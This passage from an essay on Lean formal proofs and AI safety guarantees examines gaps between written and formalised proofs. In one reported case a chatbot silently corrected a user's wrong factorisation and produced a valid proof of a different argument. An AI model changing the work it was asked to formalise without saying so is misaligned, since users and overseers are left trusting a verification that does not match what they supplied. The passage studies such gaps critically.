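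A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The Lean code therefore verified the theorem but not the argument the user had supplied.

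Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the written Navier–Stokes proof controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean lemma needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The differences they document are in intermediate results, and they accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct. Coretto nevertheless cites their paper as showing that the Lean theorem establishes less than OpenAI claimed.

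A safety guarantee is unaffected if the formal proof reaches the same final statement as the written proof by a different route, but the difference matters if someone reuses a lemma or a constant from the written version. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a paper on a related fluid problem, handles this well by listing places where its written and Lean proofs differ and stating that the Lean version does not verify every intermediate estimate. Separate AI-assisted audits compared the formal statements with the manuscript. Such audits are useful but not conclusive, since an AI reviewer missed false statements in the AI4SLT project.

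These cases also show a weakness in the training method that Dalrymple and colleagues outline for AI provers. Under that method, a formal statement counts as a correct translation if the AI can prove it and it is useful for proving other statements, as the original was. The lemma with m + 5 derivatives would pass this test, because Lean accepted it and the main proof did not need the stronger version.

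A mathematician can at least compare a Lean theorem with a precise written one, but nobody has yet written a precise version of "the system causes no harm".
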